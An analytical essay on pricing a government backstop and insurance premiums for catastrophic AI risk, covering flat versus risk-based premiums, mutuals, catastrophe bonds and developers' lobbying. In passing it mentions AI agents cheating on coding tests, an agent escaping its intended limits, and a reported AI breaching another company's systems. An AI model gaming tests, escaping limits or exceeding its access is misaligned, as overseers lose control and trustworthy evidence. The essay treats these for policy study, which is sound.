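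The fees would go toward safety research and other AI programs instead of a reserve for claims, so the plan works more like a tax on risk than ordinary insurance. For the worst disasters, that may be all a premium can do, since no government could pay claims after human extinction.

### Layers borrowed from nuclear power

The July 2026 coalition report by Trout and colleagues outlines layered coverage in which private insurance and industry money pay first and the government pays last, as in the system for nuclear accidents. AIUC led the report, whose 37 authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, not all of them endorse every claim. Such a system would bring business to insurers and brokers and give developers protection.

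CSIS recommended a similar structure in September. Its paper, which received funding from the nonprofit Fathom, also recommends licensing organizations to verify AI safety, an idea Fathom developed. A Fathom employee also co-wrote the coalition report, so the two reports are less independent than they look.

According to CSIS, the coalition's design has developers keep roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry pool cover the low tens of billions. In the coalition's report, however, $500 million and about $13 billion are the sizes of the nuclear program's layers, and the coalition calls the proportions of its own AI tower illustrative.

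Neither report has a rule for what each developer should pay for the government's layer, which could be the largest. If the first layer is $500 million, the industry pool is $20 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the government would owe $79.5 billion. If each of five developers had a 0.2% chance of causing such a disaster each year, the government's expected cost would be $795 million a year. The coalition report mentions that the government could charge premiums and set security and transparency requirements in exchange for this coverage, but it doesn't propose a total premium or a way to divide it among developers.

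CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but calibrate it only after a national database has collected information on AI incidents. It adds that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. The government would spend no cash in that case, but it would still bear the risk, and a guarantee worth $795 million a year is a subsidy even in years without a payout.

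Waiting to collect data on chatbot errors and data breaches would help insurers price ordinary policies, but it would help much less in pricing a $100 billion disaster. If the first good evidence is the disaster itself, Congress would set the price in a hurry, as it did for terrorism in 2002, when it charged nothing in advance.

Some proposals control risk through conditions instead of prices. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) calls for compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest ones, with eligibility rules that the government could update. A developer that did not meet the rules would lose access to this coverage. This would avoid the need to estimate each developer's risk precisely, but a developer just above the standard would gain nothing by becoming safer.

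### Developers insuring one another

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and forbid them to buy it from insurance companies they own individually. Since no ordinary insurer would sell that much cover, the developers would have a strong reason to set up a joint mutual. If they refused, the government could force insurers to form a pool and charge the developers more.

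A mutual could borrow engineers from its members. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, all of AIUC, adds that it could enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. The nuclear operators' mutual charges members according to confidential safety grades, so joint ownership doesn't have to mean equal premiums. But Trout accepts that AI insurers would struggle to judge how risk differs between companies. They would probably rely on rough measures such as the scale of a company's operations, which may discourage a developer from growing too fast but give it little reason to be more careful at a given size.

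The mutual's cover would also be small. At $2 billion, it would pay 2% of a $100 billion loss.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make the industry responsible for much more. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would owe the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose the damage is $100 billion, the responsible developer can pay $40 billion, and two of its four rivals count as twice as risky as the other two. The riskier two would owe $20 billion each, and the other two would owe $10 billion each.

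Friedman compares this formula to the FDIC's, but the inputs he suggests, such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI products, mostly measure size, whereas the FDIC also uses examiners' grades. A large, careful developer could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one. The plan would still give developers a reason to watch one another, and the formula could include conduct if someone found a reliable way to measure it.

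### A price from investors

Catastrophe bonds would let investors set the overall price. Investors put money into a fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes adding a surcharge to each developer's payment based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Of the five proposals, this one ties price to conduct most directly, though the index doesn't exist yet.

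The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for the uncertainty. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the same rates, covering $100 billion would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year, five to seven times the expected loss. A government could charge less, but taxpayers would then bear the uncertainty instead of investors.

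The payout rule affects incentives too. A bond that paid when the industry's total losses passed a threshold would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but it would spread the cost of one developer's failure across the others.

### The case for one price

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on which outcomes are possible. That gives a uniform AI premium a better justification than most of the eight programs ever had.

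No developer has caused a catastrophe on this scale, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose five developers operate for five years. If each had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, all five would avoid one about 95% of the time. If the yearly chance were 10%, they would still do so about 7% of the time. Distinguishing a developer with a 0.2% yearly chance from one with a 0.1% chance would take centuries of loss data.

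Expert estimates vary too widely to fill the gap. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. With this much disagreement about the total risk, an agency would probably struggle to defend charging two companies slightly different premiums.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has yet imagined some AI catastrophes, so no one can assign them probabilities. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund supported Carpenter's research. One of the six tests of insurability in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is whether both the probability and the size of a loss can be assessed.

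Failures may also be correlated. The coalition report estimates that three companies supply the models used in more than 80% of deployments. If the same attack worked on all their models, or if agents from several developers caused a disaster by interacting, it might be impossible to say whose premium should have been higher.

Even an accurate grade could soon be out of date. According to the coalition report, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so by December a premium set in January might apply to a model with very different abilities.

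Finally, setting premiums more precisely than the evidence supports invites lawsuits, while a flat premium leaves much less to dispute. A developer charged $300 million while its rival paid $150 million would demand to see the evidence, and an expert judgment that it was twice as dangerous would be difficult to defend in court. Ten states have sued over federal flood insurance prices, even though those prices rest on far better data.

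These are good reasons to distrust precise individual premiums, but weaker reasons to ignore differences between developers altogether. A flat premium is also an estimate, because it treats every developer as equally dangerous. That is reasonable only if there is no usable evidence that they differ.

### What a flat premium would cost

Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of causing a $100 billion loss. Each has an expected annual loss of $200 million, so a flat premium of $200 million would cover the pool's expected cost of $1 billion. One developer could halve its risk by spending $40 million a year on safety. This would reduce expected annual losses by $100 million, so society would gain $60 million a year.

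Under the flat premium, the pool's expected cost would fall to $900 million and every developer's bill to $180 million. The careful developer would save only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the $40 million. (This leaves out what the developer itself would lose in a disaster, such as its reputation, which might persuade it anyway.)

Now suppose that a share *s* of the reduction goes directly to the careful developer's own premium and the pool divides the rest equally. In millions of dollars, the developer saves

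*100s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 80s*

It recovers its $40 million once *s* reaches 25%.

| Share of the reduction credited to the developer | Its premium afterward | Its saving | Does the $40 million pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (flat premium) | $180 million | $20 million | No |
| 25% | $160 million | $40 million | Just |
| 50% | $140 million | $60 million | Yes |
| 100% (fully risk-based) | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |

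At 25%, the other four developers would pay $185 million each. The careful developer has half their risk but would get a discount of only about 14%. Private insurers already vary premiums more than that. According to the coalition report, good cybersecurity earns a discount of up to 25%, and nuclear premiums differ by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections.

The system can therefore be quite inaccurate and still change what a developer does. For instance, if inspectors noticed the improvement only half the time and credited only half of its value when they did, the developer would still get credit for 25% of its value on average.

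More expensive precautions need more accurate prices. If halving the risk cost $80 million, it would still be worth doing, but *s* would have to reach 75%. A cautious premium would encourage developers to take the cheapest effective precautions first, but not some of the costly ones.

### Judging developers without a loss record

A program can charge riskier developers more without knowing the absolute probability of a disaster. Congress could set the total premium at $1 billion and ask examiners only to grade developers' risk relative to one another. If they judged one developer twice as risky as each of the other four, it would pay $333 million and the others $167 million each. The same split would apply whether the true chance of disaster was 0.02% or 2%.

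Relative grades are often easier to defend than estimates of absolute risk. An examiner can judge that a dangerous model is more likely to be stolen from a company where 2,000 employees can copy it than from one where 20 can, without knowing either probability. But grades alone aren't enough to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a $40 million precaution is expected to prevent $100 million of losses. If the true risks were a tenth as high as estimated, it would prevent only $10 million of expected losses and wouldn't be worth buying.

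There is also no record of AI catastrophes to check the grades against. When the FDIC had too few bank failures to study, it predicted examiners' downgrades instead. An AI program could similarly use near misses, such as an agent escaping its intended limits or an outsider reaching a model's restricted files. It would have to assume, though, that developers with more near misses are also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

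Terrorism insurance offers a partial model for estimating losses from events that have never happened. In its 2024 data request, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying details such as the wind direction. Carpenter wants the federal government to run the same kind of exercise for severe AI risks.

The Atlanta exercise mainly covered the size of the losses, though, and left out how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both their probability and their cost. Good scenarios would include the points at which someone could have prevented the disaster. Underwriters could then judge whether each developer's safeguards would have worked at those points, which would give them a reason to charge developers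 different prices.

Insurers' record suggests that merely identifying a danger in advance helps. Trout found that life insurers, which plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers, which had not foreseen long lockdowns, lost heavily. He also found that cyber insurers had priced their total losses well, but that this was little evidence that they charged each customer the right price. For a backstop with five customers, pricing each one correctly matters as much as pricing total losses.

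### Why a test score is not a probability

Tests of developers' models could also provide evidence for a grade. If a testing company gave AI agents from two developers the same tasks, and one cheated in 1% of runs and the other in 50%, that would be a reason to doubt that the two developers are equally risky.

The coalition report notes that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards, and recommends using test results to price ordinary insurance for AI agents. Tests of normal use would show how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks would show how badly. This approach is sensible for a company that uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions, because the test can closely resemble the job.

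A catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid, is much further removed from a test of whether an agent cheats on coding tasks, and nobody knows how many instances of cheating occur for each catastrophe. The rates are also per run, so a model with a low rate and a billion users could cause more harm than one with a higher rate and few users. A less capable model may cheat more often but be unable to do much damage. The tests also don't measure whether a developer protects its models from theft.

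A developer may also offer several models that behave differently. If one model cheated in 5% of runs and another in 40%, the agency would have to decide how much weight to give each when setting the company's price, and those weights could change with the next release.

If an agency set premiums in proportion to cheating rates, a developer with a 50% rate would pay 50 times as much as one with a 1% rate. Test results alone can't justify a difference that large. They could reasonably support a modest surcharge when combined with security inspections, incident reports and expert judgment, and the five-developer example suggests that such a surcharge can be enough to matter.

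Linking premiums to a test also gives developers a reason to train for the test. With *s* at 25%, a developer that made its risk appear to fall by half would save $40 million, the same as one that really halved it. If faking the reduction cost $5 million, cheating would be the better investment, and the pool would collect $100 million a year less than its expected losses.

Inspectors would need to change their tests often and keep some of them secret. It also matters who hires them. According to CSIS, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects developers that choose and pay their own verifiers to shop around for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers and that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier with only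 five possible customers would still risk losing much of its business if it offended one. A backstop agency could avoid that problem by choosing the verifiers itself and paying them out of the premiums.

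## Would safer AI developers ask for risk-based premiums?

A developer that is safer than its rivals could save money under a backstop that charges by risk, but no leading developer appears to have said publicly whether it wants one. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed plan for regulating frontier AI that never mentions insurance or premiums. The law professor Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements, but he doesn't name them. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote July's coalition report on AI insurance, but the report doesn't commit either company.

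### How a company can gain from a charge it pays

Suppose five developers owe a total of $1 billion a year for a backstop, and one is half as risky as each of the others. A flat premium would cost each developer $200 million. Risk-based premiums would cost the safer one $111 million and the others $222 million each. The safer developer would save $89 million, and each of its rivals would pay $22 million more.

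*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why a company can also benefit from its rivals' extra costs. It can profit even from a charge that raises its own costs, as long as the charge raises the market price by more.

Suppose half the developers are safe, half are risky, and premiums depend on sales. A flat premium adds $1 to the cost of each unit of AI service. Risk-based premiums add 50 cents for safe developers and $1.50 for risky ones. If competition limits the price increase to 80 cents in either case, the flat premium costs every developer 20 cents a unit. Under risk-based premiums, risky developers lose 70 cents a unit and safe ones gain 30 cents, leaving the safe developers better off than if nobody paid a premium.

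This works only if the premium grows with sales. A fixed yearly bill doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so rivals have little reason to raise their prices. A large enough bill might still slow a rival's research, but $22 million wouldn't in an industry that, as Weil notes, raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power. If the backstop instead cost $12 billion a year, about what investors might charge for $100 billion of cover, the safer developer would pay $1.33 billion and each rival $2.67 billion, a gap worth lobbying over.

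A low premium could also help a developer recruit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how he tries to spread good practices. When someone joins because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Recruits would find a discount from an independent examiner more convincing than a company's own account of its safety.

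Weil expects insurers to charge extra when they can't tell how risky a developer is, which he calls a tax on opacity. A developer that had already paid for good tests and monitoring would pay lower premiums, partly because insurers could see what it was doing. But he doubts that private premiums would reflect the most extreme catastrophes, since an insurer can't lose more than it has. The safer developer's discount for those risks would have to come from the government's pricing.

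### Employers who wanted their own rates

American employers once faced a similar choice. In January 1932 Wisconsin passed the country's first unemployment insurance law, which gave each employer a separate account. An employer paid 2% of its payroll until the account held $55 per worker, then 1% until it held $75, then nothing until layoffs drew the balance down. This was an early form of experience rating, which bases a premium on the payer's own past claims. The economist John R. Commons, whose students drafted the law, thought accident insurance had pushed employers to make factories safer, and he hoped to discourage layoffs in the same way.

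Wisconsin's manufacturers generally opposed compulsory insurance. Separate accounts made it easier to accept, because a company with steady work wouldn't pay for other companies' layoffs. Some employers elsewhere were keener. When Congress took up unemployment insurance in 1935, Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive, argued for rewarding stable employers. Kodak could expect a low rate under such a system because it had evened out its work by making film in slow months and storing it.

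Supporters of a single pooled fund replied that no employer could prevent a depression. Congress left the choice to the states, but a state could cut an employer's rate below the standard 2.7% only on the basis of that employer's record. Employers who wanted lower taxes therefore had to ask for experience rating, and every state had adopted it by 1948. Congress could do the same for an AI backstop by allowing discounts only for measured safety.

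Caps on rates and taxable wages later weakened the incentive. In Florida, an employer pays tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages. The rate ranges from 0.1% to 5.4%, so the tax is $7 to $378 per worker. If a seasonal builder's layoffs cost the fund $1,000 a year per worker, other employers cover at least $622 of that, and one more layoff adds nothing to the builder's tax. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that incomplete experience rating accounted for about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs.

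Experience rating also gives employers a reason to contest former workers' claims. An AI developer whose premium rose with every reported near miss would have a similar reason to report fewer.

Many employers who backed experience rating did so once some charge looked likely. AI developers don't yet face a likely charge, which may be why they have said so little about premiums.

### What developers have supported so far

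Developers have taken positions on other rules that affect some developers more than others. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that Anthropic helped pass both, along with a law in Illinois. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that developers like Anthropic should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53, and in August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat companies that followed federal or European agreements as complying with the state's rules.

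By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing its own federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the proposal line by line. A federal agency would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The law would override state rules on the same risks. It would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits.

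| Law, proposal or action | Who bears the cost | Does the cost vary with risk among the largest developers? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly developers above thresholds for computing power and revenue | No, apart from penalties for violations |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and have over $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending | The basic duties don't, but fines and bans can |
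| Anthropic's October draft bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Only if a court blocks a model as dangerous |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Developers of the most capable models | Slightly, through safeguards that depend on how a model is used, and liability after harm |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | It follows the company's own view of its risk |

Nearly all of these rules use size or capability to decide who must comply, then give everyone above the line much the same duties. Most of the exceptions set a minimum safety standard that a developer either meets or fails. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. A developer far safer than this rule required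 would gain no more from it than one that barely passed.

The draft drew heavy criticism after Politico published it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that officials who wanted to block a model would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to them or to the evaluators. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December Amodei conceded that the clause overriding state laws was too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*). He listed five measures that Anthropic would support, which included compulsory testing and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, but not a premium.

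The closest Amodei has come to stating a view on risk-based charges is a comment about lawsuits. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault." By that principle, a careful company shouldn't pay for harm caused by a careless one, which fits risk-based premiums better than flat ones. But he was defending existing liability law, and it would be a stretch to read the sentence as support for a government insurance scheme.

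The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei also says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cared only about raising its rivals' costs wouldn't give them six weeks to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training in the summer after its AI breached another company's systems, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause.

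Political spending shows sharper disagreement. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a rival group, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. The two sides disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether states should write them, so their spending is weak evidence of how either would divide insurance premiums among developers.

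### Why a safe developer might prefer one rate

A developer can't be sure how examiners will grade it. Suppose they will judge one of the five developers twice as risky as the others, so that it pays $333 million and the rest pay $167 million each. Before the grades come out, a developer expects to pay less than the flat $200 million only if it puts its chance of getting the bad grade below 20%. All five might believe that, even though one of them will get the bad grade. A developer that dislikes uncertainty would want an even lower chance before giving up the flat rate.

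Grades would also change, since Weil would have insurers reassess a developer after a major new training run or if it let anyone download a model. A developer that lobbied for risk-based premiums because it had a better grade than its competitors this year might soon pay the highest premium.

A developer that campaigns by warning about AI's dangers may also raise the total bill. In September, Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers’ Safety Warnings*). If warnings like that persuaded Congress to double the total to $2 billion, the safer developer in the first example would pay $222 million even with its discount, which is more than the original flat premium.

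A high premium might hurt a developer in court. American courts generally don't let juries treat a company's insurance as evidence of negligence, but the inspection behind a premium could still be used against the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common in an industry. An inspector's report that a developer had skipped a precaution its rivals took could be very useful to someone suing it. Congress could keep such reports out of court, as it does with the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes. It could also keep developers' risk grades secret, as bank regulators do with banks' grades for fear of runs, but then a safe developer couldn't advertise its discount.

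This objection is weaker for Anthropic than it looks. Its June framework would have independent evaluators publish reviews of each developer's risk reports, including any disagreements with them. A plaintiff could learn a lot from those reviews even if nobody set a premium.

Anthropic has a better reason to worry about who sets the price. Hashim describes it as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. In its framework, Anthropic suggests letting the regulator seek penalties only for specific violations, not on the basis of its own assessment of risk. A risk-based premium would probably require the kind of official judgment that Anthropic wants to restrain. The company might accept risk grades from private insurers or an industry mutual but object to them from a government agency. Developers with enough leverage over the government might also bargain for a low price for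 everyone instead of arguing over grades.

The strongest reason to expect safer developers not to ask for risk-based premiums is that a uniform rule can give them much of what they want. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, a small coal company accused the miners' union and large mines of conspiring to impose one high wage on the whole industry. The large mines had more machinery and needed fewer workers per ton, so the same wage would hurt them less. The economist Oliver Williamson used the case in 1968 to explain how a seemingly equal cost can keep smaller competitors out.

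Suppose a new security rule costs $300 million to meet, and the safest developer has already spent the money. Each of its rivals must still spend $300 million, which gives it a one-time advantage of that amount over each of them. The risk-based premiums in the first example would give it an advantage of only $111 million a year over each rival, and it would have to defend its grade every year to keep that advantage. The rule is worth less to it in the long run, but the benefit is much more certain.

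### The charge of capture

Critics already accuse Anthropic of using safety rules to lock in its own dominance, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted when the June proposals came out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of capturing regulators by spreading fear.

Amodei replied that SB 53 can't be a plot against startups because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic has also asked for federal transparency rules to apply only to the largest developers. That is a good answer for small companies, but it doesn't rule out an attempt to burden OpenAI or Google. Khan, writing about OpenAI's version of audits and evaluations, points out that they would still be a barrier to a startup once it grew large enough to compete at the frontier.

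Hashim, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's business interests made the October draft of the bill too weak. If Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals, a bill that made dangerous models hard to block would be an odd choice. The draft looks more like an attempt by the company to protect itself from the government. The training delay doesn't fit the capture theory well either, since it burdens only Anthropic.

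A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. An accurate risk-based premium raises a rival's costs only by as much as the rival's extra risk costs everyone else. The uniform wage in the coal case lacked this justification, because having fewer machines didn't make a small mine more harmful to outsiders.

A risk-based premium could be inaccurate. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmarks for self-improving AI will decide what counts as dangerous, and the same would be true of whoever writes the premium formula. A developer that never lets people download its models would gain from a heavy surcharge on developers that do, whether or not the evidence supported one. A developer with fewer users might want premiums to depend on the number of users. Regulatory capture would be easier to hide in those details than in a demand for a flat rate.

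### What would reveal a preference

Congress could fairly easily push AI developers to take a position on how premiums should be priced. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil says an amendment could connect those audits to compulsory insurance.

A developer that backed risk-based premiums before anyone had seen a grade would risk having to pay more. If it waited until it had received a good grade, its support would show only that it liked the discount. A request for a cap on the highest premium could also be a sign that a developer privately doubted its own rank.

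Any developer could act without Congress by asking an insurer to inspect it and publish the price, or by inviting the others to form a mutual with graded premiums, as nuclear operators did. The most convincing offer would come from a developer that let outsiders choose the tests and agreed in advance to pay a higher premium if it did badly.

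## Bargaining power of a few large AI developers

Developers that disagree about how to divide the cost of a backstop could still work together to get easier terms for all of them. How much they could get depends partly on what they and the government could each do without a deal.

### What developers can do without a backstop

AI developers already operate with very little insurance. According to CSIS, even OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, far above the limits on specialty AI policies, is small next to the multibillion-dollar claims against it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026,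 *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

None of this has stopped the companies from building more capable models. They can pay ordinary claims themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand. They also limit many claims by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that pays $2 million a year and suffers a $50 million loss could generally recover no more than $2 million. CSIS reports that even large companies accept such terms, which they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell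 the best models. But a contract can't limit claims by people who didn't sign it, such as those who lose power after someone uses AI to attack the grid.

Bankruptcy sets a cruder limit on what a developer will willingly pay. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which makes its fair premium $200 million, but has only $40 billion to lose. Its own expected loss is $80 million, so it wouldn't willingly pay $200 million unless it valued certainty very highly. If courts would hold it liable only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $40 million.

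The government's bargaining position is also weaker than it looks. If Congress would end up paying victims half of the $60 billion that the developer couldn't pay, the government can expect to spend $60 million a year even without a backstop. Selling the developer full cover for $80 million would raise the government's expected net cost to $120 million. The extra $60 million would go to victims who would otherwise get nothing, which may be a good reason to sell the cover. But it means the government would probably charge less for a voluntary backstop than the backstop's expected cost.

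In 1957, utilities could threaten not to build reactors more credibly than AI developers can now threaten to pause, because utilities could build coal plants instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable alternative to AI. Google and Meta have other businesses, but a pause would let their rivals get ahead.

### What the government can do without a deal

Leaving developers liable is the cheapest option, but nobody knows how far existing law reaches. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to deal with harm by AI agents. A court might also blame the customer who gave an agent its instructions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including claims that ChatGPT contributed to deaths.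 Those cases may settle some of these questions, though none resembles a $100 billion disaster.

Making cover compulsory would change the bargain more, because a developer would have to compare the premium with the cost of closing down. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, which is nearly $33 billion at an annual rate. A $200 million premium would take about 0.6% of that annual figure, and the company would surely pay it. But Congress would have to pass the law first, so developers would bargain with Congress before any insurer quoted a price.

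The government can also stop buying from a developer, as it tried to do with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district judge largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to hear the case.

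That dispute is poor evidence that developers can dictate terms to Washington, but Anthropic did not give in and its business kept growing, so it isn't good evidence of the opposite either. A law requiring every federal AI supplier to carry a set amount of insurance would be easier to defend in court than a penalty aimed at one company.

### Testing the sources of leverage

**Weight in markets and investment.** Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) noted that three American companies, including Anthropic, could go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it collapsed, chip makers, data center owners and their lenders would lose a customer they had borrowed and built for.

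This gives a government a strong reason to rescue a developer after a disaster, but not to reduce its premium beforehand. No one would expect a $200 million bill to bring down a company with $131 billion in cash, but a $20 billion bill might do so just after a disaster had wiped out much of the industry's market value.

**Military and government dependence.** A developer whose model was built into important military systems could ask for special treatment under existing law. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government indemnify defense contractors against unusually hazardous risks without charging a premium. A developer might find it easier to get free cover for one contract than to win a lower price for the whole industry. It would have less leverage if other developers sold similar models, and the February order suggests that officials were at least willing to try doing without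 one developer.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued in June that the US could lose the AI race under strict regulation because it was "only six to nine months ahead of China" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in August that too many restrictions could drive capital out of the country (Benzinga, 2026, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*).

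These arguments work better against a slow approval process than against a premium, which costs developers money but doesn't delay them. They would carry more weight against a large premium. Investors might demand $12 billion a year for $100 billion of cover, which would average $2.4 billion for each of five developers, or about 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue. China's support for AI insurance would strengthen the case for a subsidy, but it wouldn't justify charging safe and dangerous American developers the same price.

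Developers know more about their models than any agency does, and they are already using that knowledge in Congress, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Their expertise helps them most on technical details that few outsiders follow, such as which tests count toward a premium or how an examiner should treat several models from one company. The total charge is easier for outsiders to judge, because a legislator can at least compare it with the company's revenue.

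Five companies can coordinate much more easily than thousands of banks or millions of homeowners, as Olson would expect. Developers could jointly ask Congress for a low premium despite antitrust law, because the Supreme Court said in *Pennington*, a case about the coal industry's uniform wage, that companies may lobby the government together even when they hope to eliminate competition.

Large AI developers probably couldn't legally agree to stop selling to the government until it met their demands. In 1983 a group of lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal. AI developers can share a lobbyist, but jointly refusing to sell would be very risky.

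The developers' customers might be more useful allies. In an industry survey that CSIS cites, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers in six large countries wanted cover designed for AI risks. If insurers widely excluded AI from business policies, hospitals, retailers and banks could ask Congress for help, as property owners and lenders did after insurers excluded terrorism. However, those companies need cover for their own use of AI, and Congress could provide that without giving developers cheap protection.

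### Antitrust, hostility and small stakes

In September, Amodei called for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, and the response from Washington was mostly hostile. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

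Whether developers need an antitrust exemption is still in dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. That debate was about slowing AI development, but a mutual insurer in which competitors inspected one another and set one another's premiums would raise some of the same questions.

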